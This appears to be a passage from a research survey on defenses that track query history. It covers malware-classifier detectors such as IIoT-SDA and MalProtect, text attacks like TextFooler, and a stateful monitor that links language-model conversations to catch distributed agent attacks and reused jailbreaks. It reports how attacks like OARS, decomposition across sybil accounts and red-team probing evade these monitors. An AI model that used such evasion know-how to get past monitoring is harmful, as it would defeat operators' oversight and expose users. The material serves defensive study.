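A malware classifier labels programs as harmful or harmless, and the attacker wants a harmful program to be labelled harmless. IIoT-SDA (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) protects a classifier that detects malware in industrial devices. According to Feng and colleagues, the detector arranges a program's bytes in a grid, like pixels in an image, and feeds the grid to a trained encoder. It then compares each query with its 11 nearest neighbours from the same account and refuses the query if they are too close.

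Feng and colleagues attacked it with a perturbation budget of 0.2, four times the usual budget for images. The table shows success rates for the unmodified attacks, for attacks that only replace refused queries, and for full OARS, which also searches for a spacing between queries that avoids detection.

| Attack | Unmodified | Replacing refused queries | Full OARS | Average queries, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
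| NES | 10% | 10% | 97% | 3,924 |
| Square | 57% | 97% | 100% | 615 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 35% | 100% | 985 |
| QEBA | 0% | 21% | 100% | 675 |
| SurFree | 91% | 91% | 98% | 455 |
| Boundary | 0% | 11% | 30% | 398 |

IIoT-SDA was weak even against unadapted attacks, since SurFree succeeded 91% of the time. But these attacks change a program's bytes as if they were pixel brightness values, which can break the program. Feng and colleagues don't report checking whether the altered programs still ran, so their results show that OARS evades the detector but not that it produces working malware.

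### MalProtect: several signs of an attack

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) represents a program as a list of ones and zeros that records which features it has, such as a permission or a call to a system function. Because each feature is either present or absent, an attacker can't change it by a small amount. The attacker instead copies features from harmless programs into the malware until the classifier labels it harmless, which often takes 100 queries or fewer.

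The distance between two programs can be measured as the number of features that differ, and an attacker can easily increase it by adding code that never runs. Suppose a piece of malware has 50 features. One query adds 100 harmless features, and the next adds 100 different ones. The two queries differ in 200 features but still share the original 50, which the malware may need to run.

MalProtect therefore calculates several scores for each query:

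- how close it is to the nearest of the last 10,000 queries from all users
- how many features it shares with any one of them
- whether it has an unusually large number of features
- how badly an auto-encoder trained on ordinary programs reproduces it

It makes the last two comparisons twice, once against the training data and once against recent queries. A small model, either logistic regression or a neural network, combines the six scores into a decision.

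Rashid and Such tested it on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs, against an attacker who had the classifier's training data. The table shows average evasion rates across six classifiers.

| Detector | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) | DREBIN (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| Distance alone | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62% |
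| 2019 method, without its encoder | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| MalProtect | 13% | 5% | 6% |

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because the 2019 detector was tested without the encoder that made it effective against disguised images. Query history may also contribute less to the improvement than it appears. The most influential score was the auto-encoder's error compared with the training data, which can be calculated from the current query alone. The scores for similarity between queries had less influence.

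When MalProtect detects an attack, it returns the label "malware". The attacker can't easily distinguish this from an ordinary failure, which would make an OARS search harder. However, a developer who submits successive versions of a harmless app could receive the same label, because the versions share most of their features. The tests for false positives used collections of separate programs, so they may not show how often this would happen.

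Rashid and Such also tried an attacker who knew how MalProtect worked and removed some features in each round to make the queries less similar. Evasion didn't rise significantly, and sometimes fell because the attack had removed harmless features it needed. This is only one adaptive strategy, and they didn't test OARS. They also altered lists of features rather than the programs themselves, although they allowed only changes that should preserve what the program does.

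### Text

TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, removes one word at a time to find out which words matter most, then replaces those words with synonyms until the label changes. A 200-word film review can therefore produce 200 queries, each missing one word, which gives a detector many near-copies to find.

Blacklight can handle text by turning it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and hashing that list as it would an image. Feng and colleagues tested this on 100 texts, using the language model BERT as the classifier. Blacklight cut the success rate of the TextFooler attack from 100% to 0%.

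A preliminary version of OARS for text measured the spacing between queries by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The attack added or removed words and spaces until the queries were far enough apart. It succeeded 78% of the time but changed 20% of the words on average. That is 40 words in a 200-word review, which a reader would probably notice. The result shows that refusals also reveal useful information in text, but it is weaker than the image results, where the changes are slight.

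Feng and colleagues give no false positive rate for text. People often send successive drafts of the same document, so the rate could be high.

### Linking requests to a language model

Some misuse of language models involves near-copies of the same prompt, as when someone repeatedly tries to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. But a person can also pursue a harmful project through requests that share little wording and seem harmless individually. A detector that looks for matching text may miss the purpose that connects them.

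Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a 2025 case in which Anthropic identified a cyberattack operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. They built a monitor that tries to make such connections while requests are still arriving:

1. An ordinary safety monitor reads each request with its conversation and scores how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
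2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which contain related conversations from all accounts. It joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
3. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The system adds up the highest scores.
4. If the total is high enough, or the new request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related conversations and decides whether to refuse it.

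Suppose a cluster of conversations is reviewed when its four highest scores total at least 2. Four conversations that each score 0.5 would trigger a review, even though each one alone might not justify a refusal. QPA also adds up weak evidence, but it links queries that look alike, whereas this monitor groups conversations by meaning and has a language model make the final decision.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation, and few requests need the final review. About 99% of the traffic therefore had almost no extra delay.

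Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in ordinary records of coding and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests. With 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of ordinary conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. When set to catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor wrongly refused 4.3% of ordinary conversations and the ordinary monitor 9%.

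The gains are modest, and the false positive rates are high. A rate of 1.47% means 14,700 refusals per million ordinary conversations. The advantage was larger with only 10 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, and on a real service harmful conversations may be much rarer than one in 100. Both monitors relied on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, so a stronger model might do better.

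Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found weaknesses in how it grouped conversations, and they found that ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory too long, causing false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

The tests also showed that the monitor helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. People reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts, so the monitor became more likely to flag these variants as it gathered related evidence.

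The monitor's memory raises a greater privacy concern than a store of image hashes because the operator must keep the text of earlier conversations for a language model to read. This includes conversations from innocent users whose requests looked suspicious.

Sybil accounts would remain a problem even if a defender could perfectly judge the conversations in a group. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), a study of 91 tasks, finds that when a service can't tell which users are pooling answers and attackers can retry, even an ideal defender can't keep both wrongful refusals and successful attacks low. Doing so would require independent evidence linking the accounts, or a real cost for new identities and retries.
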